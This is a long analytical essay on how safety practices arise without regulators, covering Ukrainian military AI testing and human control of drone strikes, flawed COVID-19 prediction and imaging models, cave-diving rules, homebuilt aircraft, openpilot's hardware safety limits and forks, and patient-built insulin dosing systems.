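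The best-documented testing practice comes from a group of volunteers who started building software to analyse video in 2022 and later became the Defence Ministry's Avengers team. Several organizations helped to label the training images, so the team wrote common labelling rules. It also created a validation dataset of images that were not in the training data. Without that separation, a model could score well by memorizing its training images. The team used the dataset to compare models and to measure false positives, cases in which a model reports an object that isn't there.

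Vetted companies can train their models on selected military data inside a protected environment. This gives small firms a resource they could not afford to build, much as registries gave open-source maintainers better login and signing tools. The practice began under improvised conditions and outlasted them, apparently because a ministry adopted it and other developers needed the data.

CSIS does not report models' error rates on the validation dataset. It mentions difficult images of military equipment, but does not say whether the dataset contains enough tractors, buses and ambulances to measure how often a model mistakes one for a military vehicle. One of the few published figures is for Zvook, a network of microphones that warns of incoming aircraft and missiles. CSIS says it has a false-positive rate of 1.6%, but a false alarm has quite different consequences from a mistake by an armed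 drone.

Results for guidance are more impressive but less carefully defined. Several of Bondar's interviewees agreed that automated navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO* (2026) gives a rise from 30–50% to 80%. The starting points may differ because CSIS reports a rate close to 10–20% for typical missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. These figures are estimates from people close to the programme, not results from controlled trials, and CSIS counts a strike as successful if it lands within a reasonable distance of the target. In October 2025, OSW thought the technology needed further development before wide use.

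Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine was "very far from killer robots" and that Ukrainians were "more open to testing" than Western bureaucracies. But being open to testing doesn't mean the tests are demanding. A team can try twenty products in a month and quickly learn which ones fly without learning how any of them behaves in a rare situation.

### The human decision

According to CSIS, people still decide whether to attack, and the software assists them. KSE Institute likewise found in 2026 that military AI in Ukraine mainly kept a person involved in the decision. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that Ukraine claimed in 2023 to be already using autonomous drones without human oversight. The accounts may use "autonomous" differently, and CSIS points out that Ukraine has no legal definition of the term.

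Even where an operator approves each target, the timing of the decision matters. The operator may then hand control to the drone, which continues if the radio link fails. If a civilian car appears ten seconds later, the operator may be unable to reverse the decision. CSIS adds that modern AI models can be unpredictable in combat and that their users often can't see why a model produced a result.

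Workload can weaken human control further. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* considers cases in which human control remains in name, but the operator has more targets than they can properly review. A record would show that someone pressed the button but not whether they had time to think, just as a maintainer's approval of a software change doesn't show that they read it.

The war is also putting pressure on the practice. OSW reported that the armed forces had begun testing drones that could find and attack vehicles autonomously, and it expected the human decision to disappear eventually. Bondar describes a longer-term aim of greater autonomy with people still making the decision to attack. These are forecasts of policy, and neither source reports a measured rate of operators rejecting the software's proposals. Such a rate would be very helpful, although a low one could mean either that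 the software was accurate or that operators had stopped checking.

### What battlefield feedback leaves out

A unit notices quickly when a drone loses its signal, misses a vehicle or fails to take off. Its soldiers suffer the consequences, know who made the drone, and can buy from another maker the next month. A maker that fixes these faults therefore gains sales, so b in the inequality is large.

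Protecting civilians is different because the people injured are not customers and can't review the drone on DOT-Chain. The operator may not learn who was in a damaged building, and the maker may hear only that the drone reached its target. Some soldiers and engineers will care a great deal about such cases, and CSIS reports that developers try to limit harm to civilians, especially in cities, where recognition is difficult. But the purchasing system still rewards them much more directly for hitting the intended object than for finding out that a drone hit the wrong one.

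Better reliability can reduce or increase civilian harm, and a success rate doesn't measure either effect. A drone that goes where its operator sends it is less likely to crash into a house, but it is also more likely to hit a target the operator chose by mistake. Suppose 1% of successful strikes hit a vehicle that the operator mistook for a military one. If better guidance raises the number of successful strikes from 15 to 75 per 100 launches, the expected number of these mistakes rises from 0.15 to 0.75, unless the unit launches fewer drones.

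A safety review would have to look for the failures that users don't report. Someone outside the unit and the company could test how the software handles civilian objects, examine strikes that went wrong and delay approval until the maker had fixed the problem. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Ukraine has ratified, already requires states to carry out a related review to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Neither CSIS study explains how Ukraine carries out these reviews, or whether it repeats them when a company updates its software.

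The pharmacy assistant has the same gap, though its failures are less violent. If it stops answering messages, the pharmacies will complain within a day, but a customer who feels ill after bad advice about two medicines may never connect the illness to the assistant.

Secrecy makes the Ukrainian record especially hard to judge. According to OSW, only about 14% of the government's 2024 drone contracts by value (15.4 billion of 114 billion hryvnias) went through public tenders. Officials also declined to discuss parts of the guidance technology with CSIS. Production figures are fairly easy to find, but rejected designs, failed tests and mistaken strikes may never become public. A shortage of documented civilian casualties from AI guidance is therefore weak evidence that such casualties are rare.

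Ukrainian drone companies have a good military reason not to publish flaws in their software. When the curl project publishes a flaw, its users can install the repair, but Russian forces may exploit a published drone flaw before the company can update the drones at the front. Keeping the flaw secret protects the soldiers who depend on those drones. It also means that another small company, which may have built its software from the same open-source parts, has to discover the flaw for itself.

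## What happened when many teams rushed to build AI for COVID-19?

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce and doctors couldn't tell which patients would become dangerously ill. Hundreds of research teams trained AI models to diagnose the disease or predict its course. They had no common authority, and they worked urgently because people were dying. Unlike Ukraine's drone makers, who seldom publish their failed tests, these teams published a great deal, often within weeks, so outsiders could check their work.

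### Models that read chest images

Many teams trained models to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which are cheap and quick, or in CT scans, which show the body in cross-section. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper on such models from 1 January to 3 October 2020.

| Stage | Papers left |
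|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| Duplicates removed | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 319 |
| Method documented well enough to reproduce | 61 |
| Model of potential clinical use | 0 |

According to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, the version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* includes 62 papers instead of 61, and the final row is still zero.

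Roberts and colleagues excluded 258 of the 319 relevant papers because they were poorly documented. Many didn't explain how the team had chosen its final model or prepared the images. Roberts and colleagues stress that some of the models in the excluded papers may be good. They judged each paper only on its text, even when the missing detail was in the team's public code, and this rule excluded several papers published in leading journals. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) reported that none of 415 tools was fit for use, but Roberts and colleagues assessed only the remaining 61 papers in full.

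Of those 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven were too unclear to rate as low-risk. "Bias" here means a flaw in the study that probably makes the model look better than it is.

### Predicting who would become ill

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) was a running review in the BMJ, a medical journal, of models using any kind of patient data. By 7 April 2020 it already included 66 models, all with a high or unclear risk of bias. The final version includes 731 models or tests of models from 412 studies, covering research up to February 2021.

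Once laboratory tests were widely available, the reviewers focused on prognosis, meaning predictions of who would fall ill, deteriorate or die. They rated 545 of these 606 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 as low. Small samples were the most common problem. The median team developed its model on 414 people, 74 of whom had the outcome being predicted. With so few cases, a model can easily fit chance patterns in its sample.

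Wynants and colleagues identified eight models that performed adequately in a study with a low risk of bias. Four of them, the QCovid models, estimate the risk of hospital admission and death for men and women in the British population. The other four, called PRIEST, ISARIC4C Deterioration, Carr and Xie, are for hospital patients. PRIEST and Carr both build on NEWS2, a general warning score that predates the pandemic and uses measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. Wynants and colleagues still wanted independent teams to test all eight further.

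A model can perform adequately and still add little to what doctors could learn more simply. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 22 published models, including Xie and an early version of Carr, and tested them on 411 patients at a London hospital. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

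The best models for predicting deterioration scored 0.78, while the patient's oxygen level on arrival scored 0.76 on its own. Age alone scored 0.76 for predicting death. None of the 22 models was consistently more useful than these single measurements. The study covered 411 patients at one hospital, so it could have missed a small advantage, but a small advantage would not justify so much work.

### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

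Suppose a team takes X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one archive and X-rays of other people from a second. The archives used different machines and settings, so the COVID-19 images have slightly more contrast. A model can then get nearly every answer right by learning that high contrast means COVID-19. If the team tests the model on other images from the same two archives, contrast still predicts the right answer, and the team reports an excellent result.

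*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) shows how badly this can go wrong. Dhont and colleagues used one collection from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain and another, COVIDx, that computer scientists had assembled from six online sources. In COVIDx, all the images without COVID-19 came from one source and all those with it came from the other five. They trained several models on each collection and on mixtures of the two, and measured the share of COVID-19 X-rays that the models detected.

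| Training images | Detected in new images from the same sources | Detected in the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| All from Valencia | 59–71% | 57–72%, on COVIDx |
| All from COVIDx | 77–87% | 41–55%, on Valencia |
| COVID-19 from COVIDx, the rest from Valencia | 84–94% | 4–8%, with the sources swapped |
| COVID-19 from Valencia, the rest from COVIDx | 98–100% | 42–80%, with the sources swapped |

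The third row is the clearest case. One of its models found about 282 of 300 COVID-19 X-rays in the ordinary test. When Dhont and colleagues swapped the sources, so that the COVID-19 images came from Valencia, it found about 15. It had learned to classify images from Valencia as healthy. In the fourth row, the models still flagged many COVID-19 X-rays after the swap, but most of the X-rays they flagged were not COVID-19 cases.

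Blacking out everything outside the lungs didn't help the models trained on COVIDx, so they weren't relying only on labels printed at the edge of the image. Dhont and colleagues attribute the problem to overall differences in the pixels, such as contrast and noise, which a person looking at the X-rays might not notice.

Age can mislead a model in the same way. Sixteen of the 61 papers in Roberts and colleagues' review used a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as their comparison group. A model trained on these and on adults with COVID-19 can succeed by telling children from adults. Many of the papers didn't mention the children's ages, and many credited the images to whoever had reposted them instead of the original team. People also merged existing datasets and published the result under a new name, so some teams unknowingly tested models on images they had trained on.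 Documentation was lost as people copied the data, which can happen just as easily when developers copy a model or an agent.

### What an outside test can catch

External validation means testing a model on data from a source not used in its development. A hospital that contributed no training images could run the model on images from its own patients, both with and without COVID-19. If the model has learned to recognize archives, its accuracy should fall sharply. The pharmacy team could likewise test its assistant on messages from a pharmacy that supplied none of the training messages.

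A much easier check was available almost from the start. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and had a model predict which dataset the image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of datasets. They posted the paper in April 2020 and urged other researchers to run similar checks, but could not require them to.

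External validation can also miss shortcuts that still work in the new hospital. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their models lost half of their predictive performance on outside images. They suspected that some of the remaining performance was spurious too, because the models used the patient's position, which differed between sick and healthy people in both datasets. Very ill patients are often X-rayed lying down, and a model that detects this position may look accurate in many hospitals without recognizing the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend also examining which parts of the image a model relies on.

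Careful data collection helps but isn't guaranteed to prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. But DeGrave and colleagues found that models still took shortcuts when all the images came from one Spanish region.

### What the teams kept and what they skipped

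Teams very consistently published their work and reported a performance figure. They were much less consistent about the practices that would let other people check that figure.

| Practice | How many did it |
|---|---|
| Offering the model in a form clinicians could use | 161 of 381 new prognostic models |
| Publishing the model's full equation | 80 of 381 new prognostic models |
| Comparing predicted with observed risks in a plot | 156 of 606 prognostic models and tests |
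| Publishing code | 13 of 61 image papers |
| Publishing the trained parameters as well | 7 of 61 image papers |
| Testing on images from a truly separate source | 12 of 61 image papers |

The first two rows are the most worrying, because teams were twice as likely to package a model for bedside use as to publish the equation needed to test it properly. Gupta and colleagues had to leave out some models whose equations had not been published.

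Neither review counted ethics approvals. Gupta and colleagues got approval for their study, and hospitals usually require it before researchers can use private records, so teams probably still sought approval when a hospital controlled the data. A team that downloaded public X-rays might not have needed anyone's permission.

This pattern fits the adoption inequality quite well. A paper brings its authors credit, and an online calculator may bring them users. External validation takes weeks of negotiation with another hospital and will probably make the result look worse. In Dhont and colleagues' experiment, the models trained only on Valencian images were the most consistent, but a detection rate of 59–71% is harder to publish than one of 98%. Bilal Mateen, a doctor at the research charity Wellcome Trust, told MIT Technology Review that academics get little reward for validating existing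 work.

Lack of coordination made this worse. A prediction model is close to Varian's best-shot case, since one good model that every hospital can copy is more useful than hundreds of poor ones. Ten typical teams that pooled their patients would have had about 4,000 people to learn from, rather than 400 each, if their records didn't overlap. Most teams built their own model instead. Of the 225 tests that other researchers ran on existing prognostic models, only 22 had a low risk of bias, and all 22 came from one study by Gupta and colleagues.

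### Was urgency to blame?

Roberts and colleagues think the rush was partly to blame, and they have a good case when it comes to the teams' choice of data. In the spring of 2020, teams used unsuitable public images because they had little else and wanted to help quickly.

Clinical AI had the same faults before the pandemic. DeGrave and colleagues cite 2018 work by Zech and co-authors in which models detected pneumonia partly from the text printed on X-rays. They also cite earlier research on tuberculosis and skin disease that drew sick and healthy cases from different sources. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that the pandemic had exposed problems "we've been dragging along for some time." More recently, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes these shortcuts as a general problem and offers developers a free tool that checks a dataset for problems before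 they train on it.

Both reviews covered only COVID-19 models, so they can't show whether faults became more common in 2020. But they suggest that lack of time wasn't the main cause, because teams skipped many practices that take little time. Stating how the images were resized takes one sentence, and Roberts and colleagues say that many more papers would have passed their screening if they had included it. Wynants and colleagues found that 151 of the 606 prognostic entries (25%) had sound data and design and fell short only in the statistical analysis, which the teams could have improved without data from more patients.

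I think weak incentives and gaps in expertise explain more of the failure than the deadline does. Many AI researchers didn't know enough medicine to notice that the patients in their comparison group were toddlers, and many doctors didn't know enough statistics to correct for a small sample. Urgency probably did harm by drawing so many of these teams into the field at once and by making hospitals more willing to try their work.

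The emergency was also a weaker reason for skipping tests than it seemed. Delay harms patients when doctors have nothing else to go on, but doctors could already see a patient's age and oxygen level, so waiting a few months for a model that added little to those would have done very little harm. Gupta and colleagues also managed a careful comparison under the same pressure, using patients who arrived between February and April 2020 and publishing that December.

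### From papers to patients

Most of the published models were probably never used in patient care, but some AI was. *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19* (Mann, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) identified 66 applications that hospitals and other providers used, many of them from early in the pandemic. These included symptom checkers and vital-sign monitors as well as image readers, so they are not simply the models from the two reviews that went into use. The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence in the COVID-19 Response* reports that some health systems used such tools to help allocate scarce resources, and that there was limited evidence on most of the products in use.

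The true number may be higher. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with AI vendors, and that doctors sometimes said they weren't allowed to name the software they used. Wynants feared that some tools had harmed patients, but nobody could count the cases because of this secrecy.

Wynants and colleagues urged researchers to follow TRIPOD, a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. Its successor, TRIPOD+AI, came out in 2024, explicitly covers machine learning, and includes items on fairness and on whether others can get the data and code. Fuller reporting should make faults easier to spot, but it doesn't fix a bad test. Many teams in 2020 also ignored the original TRIPOD, which was suitable for their work and had been available since 2015.

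The new checklist will probably have the most effect where someone can refuse work that doesn't meet it. A journal editor can return a paper that omits where its patients came from. Roberts and colleagues note that many of these papers left out evidence on how reliable the model's cut-off between positive and negative is, and that the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, would reject an application without it. No journal editor checks the work of a small company that sells its model without publishing a paper, and whether a regulator does depends on what the company says the product is for.

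## How do hobbyists keep dangerous projects safe?

Nobody checks most hobby projects either, yet some hobbyists have kept strict safety rules for decades. One likely reason is that they are the first to get hurt. If a cave diver is careless, the diver is the one who drowns, so the diver's share of the harm (q in the adoption inequality) is close to 1. An amateur biologist who releases a harmful organism might never fall ill. If self-protection sustains voluntary practices, they should be strong in cave diving and weak in amateur biology.

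| Hobby | Who gets hurt first | Who else could get hurt | Count of total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave diving | The diver | Dive partners and rescuers | None |
| Homebuilt aircraft | The pilot | Passengers, later owners, people on the ground | Flight hours estimated from a survey |
| Open-source insulin dosing | The user, or the user's child | Other road users, if a driver passes out | No complete count of users |
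| openpilot | The driver | Passengers and everyone else on the road | Only for devices that upload their data |
| Amateur biology | The experimenter | Neighbours, and possibly people far away | None |

As with wartime flying, a number of accidents says little about danger without a count of total activity.

### Five rules for flooded caves

A diver in a flooded cave can't swim straight up when something goes wrong, because there is rock overhead, and stirred-up silt can hide the way out. The American cave diver Sheck Exley studied what divers had done on fatal dives. In 1979 he published *Basic Cave Diving: A Blueprint for Survival*, which described safe practices alongside short accounts of people who had died without following them. The Human Diver's *Analysis from a Human Factors Perspective* counts ten rules in Exley's work and says that accident analysis is still an important part of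 all cave-diving training.

According to *American Cave Diving Fatalities 1969-2007* (Buzzacott, Zeigler and colleagues, 2009), training agencies drew three rules from this experience. Divers should run a continuous guideline to the surface, turn back after using a third of their gas, and stay at a safe depth for the gas they are breathing. In 1984 the agencies added that every diver should have cave training and carry three lights, each able to outlast the dive.

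The rule of thirds shows why such rules last. Suppose two divers start with three units of gas each and use one each on the way in. If one diver's supply fails at the furthest point, the other's remaining two units are just enough to get both out. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and a diver can check it by looking at a gauge. But it leaves little margin, and *Thirty years of American cave diving fatalities* (Potts, Buzzacott and Denoble, 2016) warns that it may not allow for delays, such as searching for the exit in silt.

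Buzzacott and colleagues examined the records of 368 American cave divers who died between 1969 and 2007. They could establish that 74 had cave training and 208 did not.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Had no continuous guideline | 12% | 60% |
| Used more than a third of their gas before turning back | 26% | 50% |
| Carried fewer than three lights | 9% | 62% |
| Breathed the wrong gas for the depth | 16% | 3% |
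| Average depth | 47 metres | 23 metres |
| Average distance into the cave | 229 metres | 79 metres |

These percentages are fairly uncertain, because two reviewers reading the same files at first agreed only about half the time on which rules a diver had broken. But the differences in the use of guidelines and lights are large enough to be probably real. Trained divers also died much deeper and further inside, which suggests that some used their skills to attempt harder dives, the kind of adaptation Rasmussen described.

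The table can't show how much any rule reduces the risk, because nobody has counted how many living divers break it. A finding that 26% of the trained divers who died had broken the rule of thirds would strongly suggest that breaking it is dangerous if only 5% of living divers do so, but not if 26% do.

Potts and colleagues looked at 161 deaths from 1985 to 2015, a period in which the annual number fell from about eight to fewer than three. The entire decline was among divers who hadn't taken the course, whose deaths fell from 66 in the first half of the period to 23 in the second. Deaths of trained divers rose from 30 to 37. That might only mean that many more people were training, but it's impossible to tell without a count of dives. As far as the reviewers could tell, 40 of the 67 trained divers who died had broken none of the rules.

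Restricted access to the caves may explain much of the decline. As landowners learned that training was available, they made it harder for untrained divers to get in. The three Florida caves with the most deaths, 111 in all, now admit only trained divers. In Australia, cave-diving deaths almost stopped after divers formed a national association in 1973 and popular caves began to admit only trained divers. Exley's rules were voluntary, but landowners could keep untrained divers out. Buzzacott and colleagues accept that restricted access and better equipment could explain the trend as well as training does.

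Ribera (2026), in *Why Cave Divers Still Die*, credits accident analysis with producing the standard practices, but finds that divers continue to die in much the same ways. This doesn't necessarily mean the rules have failed, since a rule can make deaths from running out of breathing gas rarer without eliminating them.

### Homemade aircraft

People who build their own aircraft have more supervision than cave divers, but less than one might expect. In the United States, an inspector employed or appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the finished aircraft once and reviews the builder's paperwork. In 1990, the FAA stopped requiring an inspection before the builder covers the frame. Canada still requires one, along with a test showing that fuel reaches the engine properly.

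The builder then flies the aircraft for a test period, usually 25 or 40 hours. It has to stay over water or thinly populated land and may carry only people essential to the flight. These limits protect outsiders even if the builder is incompetent. The testing itself depends on trust, because the builder ends the period by writing in the logbook that the aircraft is safe, and nobody has to see a test plan or any results. In Britain, by contrast, a test pilot from the aviation authority has to accept both the plan and the results.

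The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published the most thorough study of how this works, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). It found that from 2001 to 2010 homebuilt aircraft had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per flight hour as similar factory-built aircraft, and about 4 times as many fatal ones. The rates are estimates because the flight hours come from an annual Federal Aviation Administration survey, but survey error can't easily explain a gap this wide and consistent.

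Pilots in homebuilt accidents had more flying experience than the others, with a median of 1,000 hours compared with 810, but less in the type of aircraft they were flying, with 61 hours compared with 152. The structures that amateurs built seldom broke. More often, engines failed, often early in the aircraft's life, or pilots lost control of aircraft whose handling they hadn't yet learned. In one case from 2011, a loose fuel-line fitting caused a cabin fire about four hours into the test phase, and the pilot landed in a pasture.

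The study's findings on second-hand aircraft are especially relevant to forks, because a developer who copies an agent without its tests is in much the same position as someone who buys a used homebuilt aircraft. Of the 227 homebuilt aircraft in accidents in 2011, 125 belonged to someone who had bought them used. Ten accidents happened on the first flight of a new aircraft, and 14 on a new owner's first flight in a used one. A buyer doesn't get the builder's knowledge of the aircraft's quirks, and often doesn't get a proper flight manual, because nobody checks that the builder wrote one.

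Volunteers fill some of the gaps. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), a hobbyist organization, has technical counselors who look over projects during construction and flight advisors who help pilots prepare for the first flight. In a 2011 EAA survey, builders named technical counselors as their inspectors more often than anyone else, even though the counselors have no power to stop a project. About 64% of kit builders also said they had trained for their new aircraft before first flying it, while only 37% said their insurer required it, so a fair number apparently trained without being forced to. But the survey was voluntary, and builders who skipped the training might well have been less likely to respond.

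The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a fuel-system test, accept each builder's flight-test plan in advance, and review the results before allowing normal flights. It preserved most of the hobby's freedom and asked for evidence where accidents were concentrated.

Fatal accidents have since become less common. AviationPros' *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013* (2013) gives 50 for the year to September 2012 and 35 for the next. AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows* gives higher figures of 51 for 2014 and 40 for 2015. The average across those four years was 44. EAA reports 29 for the year to September 2024, and EAA (2026) reports 29 again for the following year. A fall from 44 to 29 is unlikely to be due to chance.

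It's harder to say what caused the decline. EAA's vice president for safety said that FAA officials credited the association's programmes, but the totals don't separate builders who used an adviser from those who didn't. Flying in general may also have become safer. AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026) reports 164 fatal accidents in 2024 across American general aviation, which covers most private flying. Homebuilt aircraft therefore accounted for about 18% of them, not far below the 21% of 2011, although the two counts cover slightly different twelve-month periods. EAA notes that accident rates per flight hour can't be calculated until the FAA's survey is available.

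### openpilot: a limit that the model can't override

openpilot is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road. Drivers who install it put other people at risk as well as themselves. comma.ai, the company that develops it, sells a device that runs the software and plugs into the car. Anyone may copy and change the code, so comma.ai has had to work out how to keep modified versions safe.

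*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that the driver must always pay attention and be able to take back control immediately, and that the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react.

A small circuit board called the panda handles the last two requirements. It sits between openpilot's computer and the car's internal network, and every command has to go through it. The panda starts letting commands through when the driver turns on cruise control and stops when the driver brakes or cancels. In between, it blocks commands outside fixed limits, such as a sudden hard left turn. A neural network decides how openpilot steers, and nobody can fully predict what it will do, but the panda runs short, conventional code that a person can read and test.

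The steering limit follows an international standard, and the limits on braking and acceleration follow a similar one for cruise control. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, at maximum steering the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A typical car in an American motorway lane has roughly 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so in the worst case it would start to cross the line in a little under a second. An alert driver might just react in time, but one looking at a phone would not, so the limits are little use without the requirement to pay attention.

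To keep drivers attentive, openpilot monitors them with a camera and sounds an alarm when they seem distracted. This is the part people most want to change, because the alarms annoy them. It runs in the main software, not on the panda, so a developer can weaken it by editing a few settings.

comma.ai told developers that they could freely change the driving model, the display, the tuning and even the sensors, as long as they left the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. This is a clever bargain. Nearly everything that makes a fork worth having is on the permitted side, so most developers give up little by complying. The current rules on the *Safety* page also allow changes to the safety code, on conditions.

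| What a fork's developer does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Changes other parts and leaves the safety code, driver monitoring and checks for excessive steering or braking intact | No penalty |
| Changes the safety code, keeps all its tests, adds tests for the changes, and passes them all | The fork can't use the openpilot trademark |
| Disables or weakens driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering or braking | comma.ai bans the developer and the fork's users from its servers |
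| Changes the safety code and drops or fails its tests | The same ban, as well as losing the trademark |

The tests send commands to the safety code and check that it blocks the dangerous ones. Unlike the pharmacist who understood question 31, the tests are copied along with the code. A developer who forks openpilot doesn't need to know why a limit exists, because a test fails when somebody removes it. The developer can delete the test too, but has to do so deliberately, in public code.

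The penalties start with a name and end with a ban, which fits Ostrom's advice that sanctions should start small. A ban cuts users off from comma connect, the online service where they can review their drives. It also deprives comma.ai of data, since the company trains its models on uploaded drives. Banning users along with the developer gives them a reason to ask whether a fork complies before they install it, though it may seem harsh because many of them never read the code.

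sunnypilot, a fork, follows the policy and passes it on. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids its developers to weaken driver monitoring, to stop the brake pedal from cancelling automatic acceleration and braking, or to turn these back on when the driver releases the brake. Anyone who builds a version that breaks comma.ai's policy loses access to sunnypilot's channels as well as comma.ai's. A second group therefore enforces the first group's rules on its own downstream developers, without comma.ai having to find them all.

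Apilot, a fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, is less strict than sunnypilot. Its developer reported that comma.ai had put it on a list of unsafe forks, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring and various convenience options. One option turns cruise control on when the driver releases the brake, which is very close to what sunnypilot prohibits, and the developer's sample settings for one Hyundai model have it switched on. With some wiring arrangements, installing Apilot also disables the car's own automatic emergency braking, which puts pedestrians at greater risk without giving them a say.

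The developer's instructions warn that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running Apilot. They also say that users are responsible for accidents and advise anyone with doubts to install the official version. The project continued despite the threat of bans. A user who never uploads data has little to lose from a ban, and the licence gives comma.ai no way to withdraw the code.

It's unclear whether the sanctions prevent crashes. Comma.ai doesn't receive driving data from the forks most likely to be dangerous, so its data can't provide a fair comparison. Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Self-Driving Systems Are A Menace To Your Safety* mentions Reddit users who had accidents with aftermarket driving systems and whose insurers refused their claims. Those stories show that accidents happen but don't give a rate per kilometre.

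Jalopnik's stronger complaint is that the driver chooses for everyone nearby. It notes that in 2016 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, asked comma.ai to show that its first product was safe. The company cancelled the product and later presented its system as research software. comma.ai has since built careful safeguards, but no regulator had to approve them before people used them on public roads.

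Small AI teams can copy the panda's design. The pharmacy team could put a short program between its agent and the wholesaler that rejects any order above 60 boxes and stops all orders when the pharmacist presses a button. Then, even if the model badly misinterpreted a request, it could not order 400 boxes. Anyone who forked the agent would also get the limit and its tests.

The design works less well for the assistant's advice. comma.ai points out that doing nothing is always a safe option for a system with an attentive driver, because the driver keeps driving. But a customer who asks the assistant about two medicines and gets no answer may take them anyway. A short program also can't measure how wrong a sentence about dosage is, the way it can check whether a steering command is within its limit.

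### Insulin dosing that patients built themselves

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies don't make. Too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little usually takes longer to become dangerous. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Before companies sold such systems, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that could link an older pump to a sensor. They published the code in 2015, according to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022).

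They designed the limits in their project, OpenAPS, to guard against too much insulin. The program sets a temporary rate that expires after about half an hour. If the computer crashes or loses contact, the pump goes back to the ordinary rate that the patient and doctor had programmed. As with openpilot, failure returns control to an arrangement that worked before. The program also caps the rate and the total amount of extra insulin it can build up in the body. The default for that total was zero, so a new user's system could reduce insulin but couldn't accumulate extra until the user deliberately raised the cap.

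AndroidAPS, a phone app that uses the same algorithm, at first only suggests doses, which users carry out themselves. They unlock automatic dosing by completing a series of objectives. They also have to build the app from the published code, because the project doesn't provide a finished copy.

Users have to build the system themselves partly for legal reasons. Anyone who distributes a finished dosing system in the United States needs authorization from the FDA, the medical regulator, and the volunteers hope that publishing only code and instructions will keep them from becoming distributors. Someone who has spent a weekend following the instructions also probably knows what the settings do and where to ask for help. The requirement keeps out impatient people, along with many who would benefit but lack the time or confidence.

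For years, most of the evidence came from these determined users, who reported excellent results but might have done well with any equipment. CREATE, a trial in New Zealand, dealt with this problem by assigning people at random.

The researchers enrolled 50 children aged 7 to 15 and 50 adults aged 16 to 70. All had used an insulin pump for at least six months, but MDedge reports that only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had used automated dosing before. After a four-week run-in, the researchers randomly assigned 97 of them to either the open-source system or a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The main measure was the share of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

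| | Before | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source automated dosing | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor | 57.7% | 54.5% |

These figures come from ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023). The open-source software began as one couple's project, and HCPLive's *open source aid systems can improve glycemic control* puts its advantage in time in target at 14 percentage points, a large benefit of over three hours a day.

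No one in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems. These results are in the trial's abstract, which appears with a letter from Murata, Takita and Kami (2022), *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. But a trial this small can easily miss rare severe events. Even with none among the 44 people in the open-source group, the results are compatible with a risk of up to about 7% over six months. Participants also knew which system they had, though their expectations could not easily change a glucose sensor's readings.

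CREATE is much stronger evidence than anything available for cave diving, homebuilt aircraft or openpilot, because it measured benefit and harm against a comparison group, in people who mostly weren't enthusiasts. New Zealand's Health Research Council paid for it, so this is another case in which volunteers built something and a public body or company funded the expensive check. But the trial tested the software under medical supervision, so it doesn't show how often someone following online instructions makes a mistake building or setting up the system.

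Regulators have been wary of the practice but haven't tried to eliminate it. In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against unauthorized dosing systems after one user received too much insulin and needed medical treatment. ACP noted in early 2023 that the open-source systems still lacked FDA approval, so patients needed doctors who were willing to learn about them. That January, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which a non-profit had developed from Loop, another patient-built app. I think this was sensible, because patients could go on taking risks with their own bodies, while an organization that wanted to supply everyone had to meet the usual standard.

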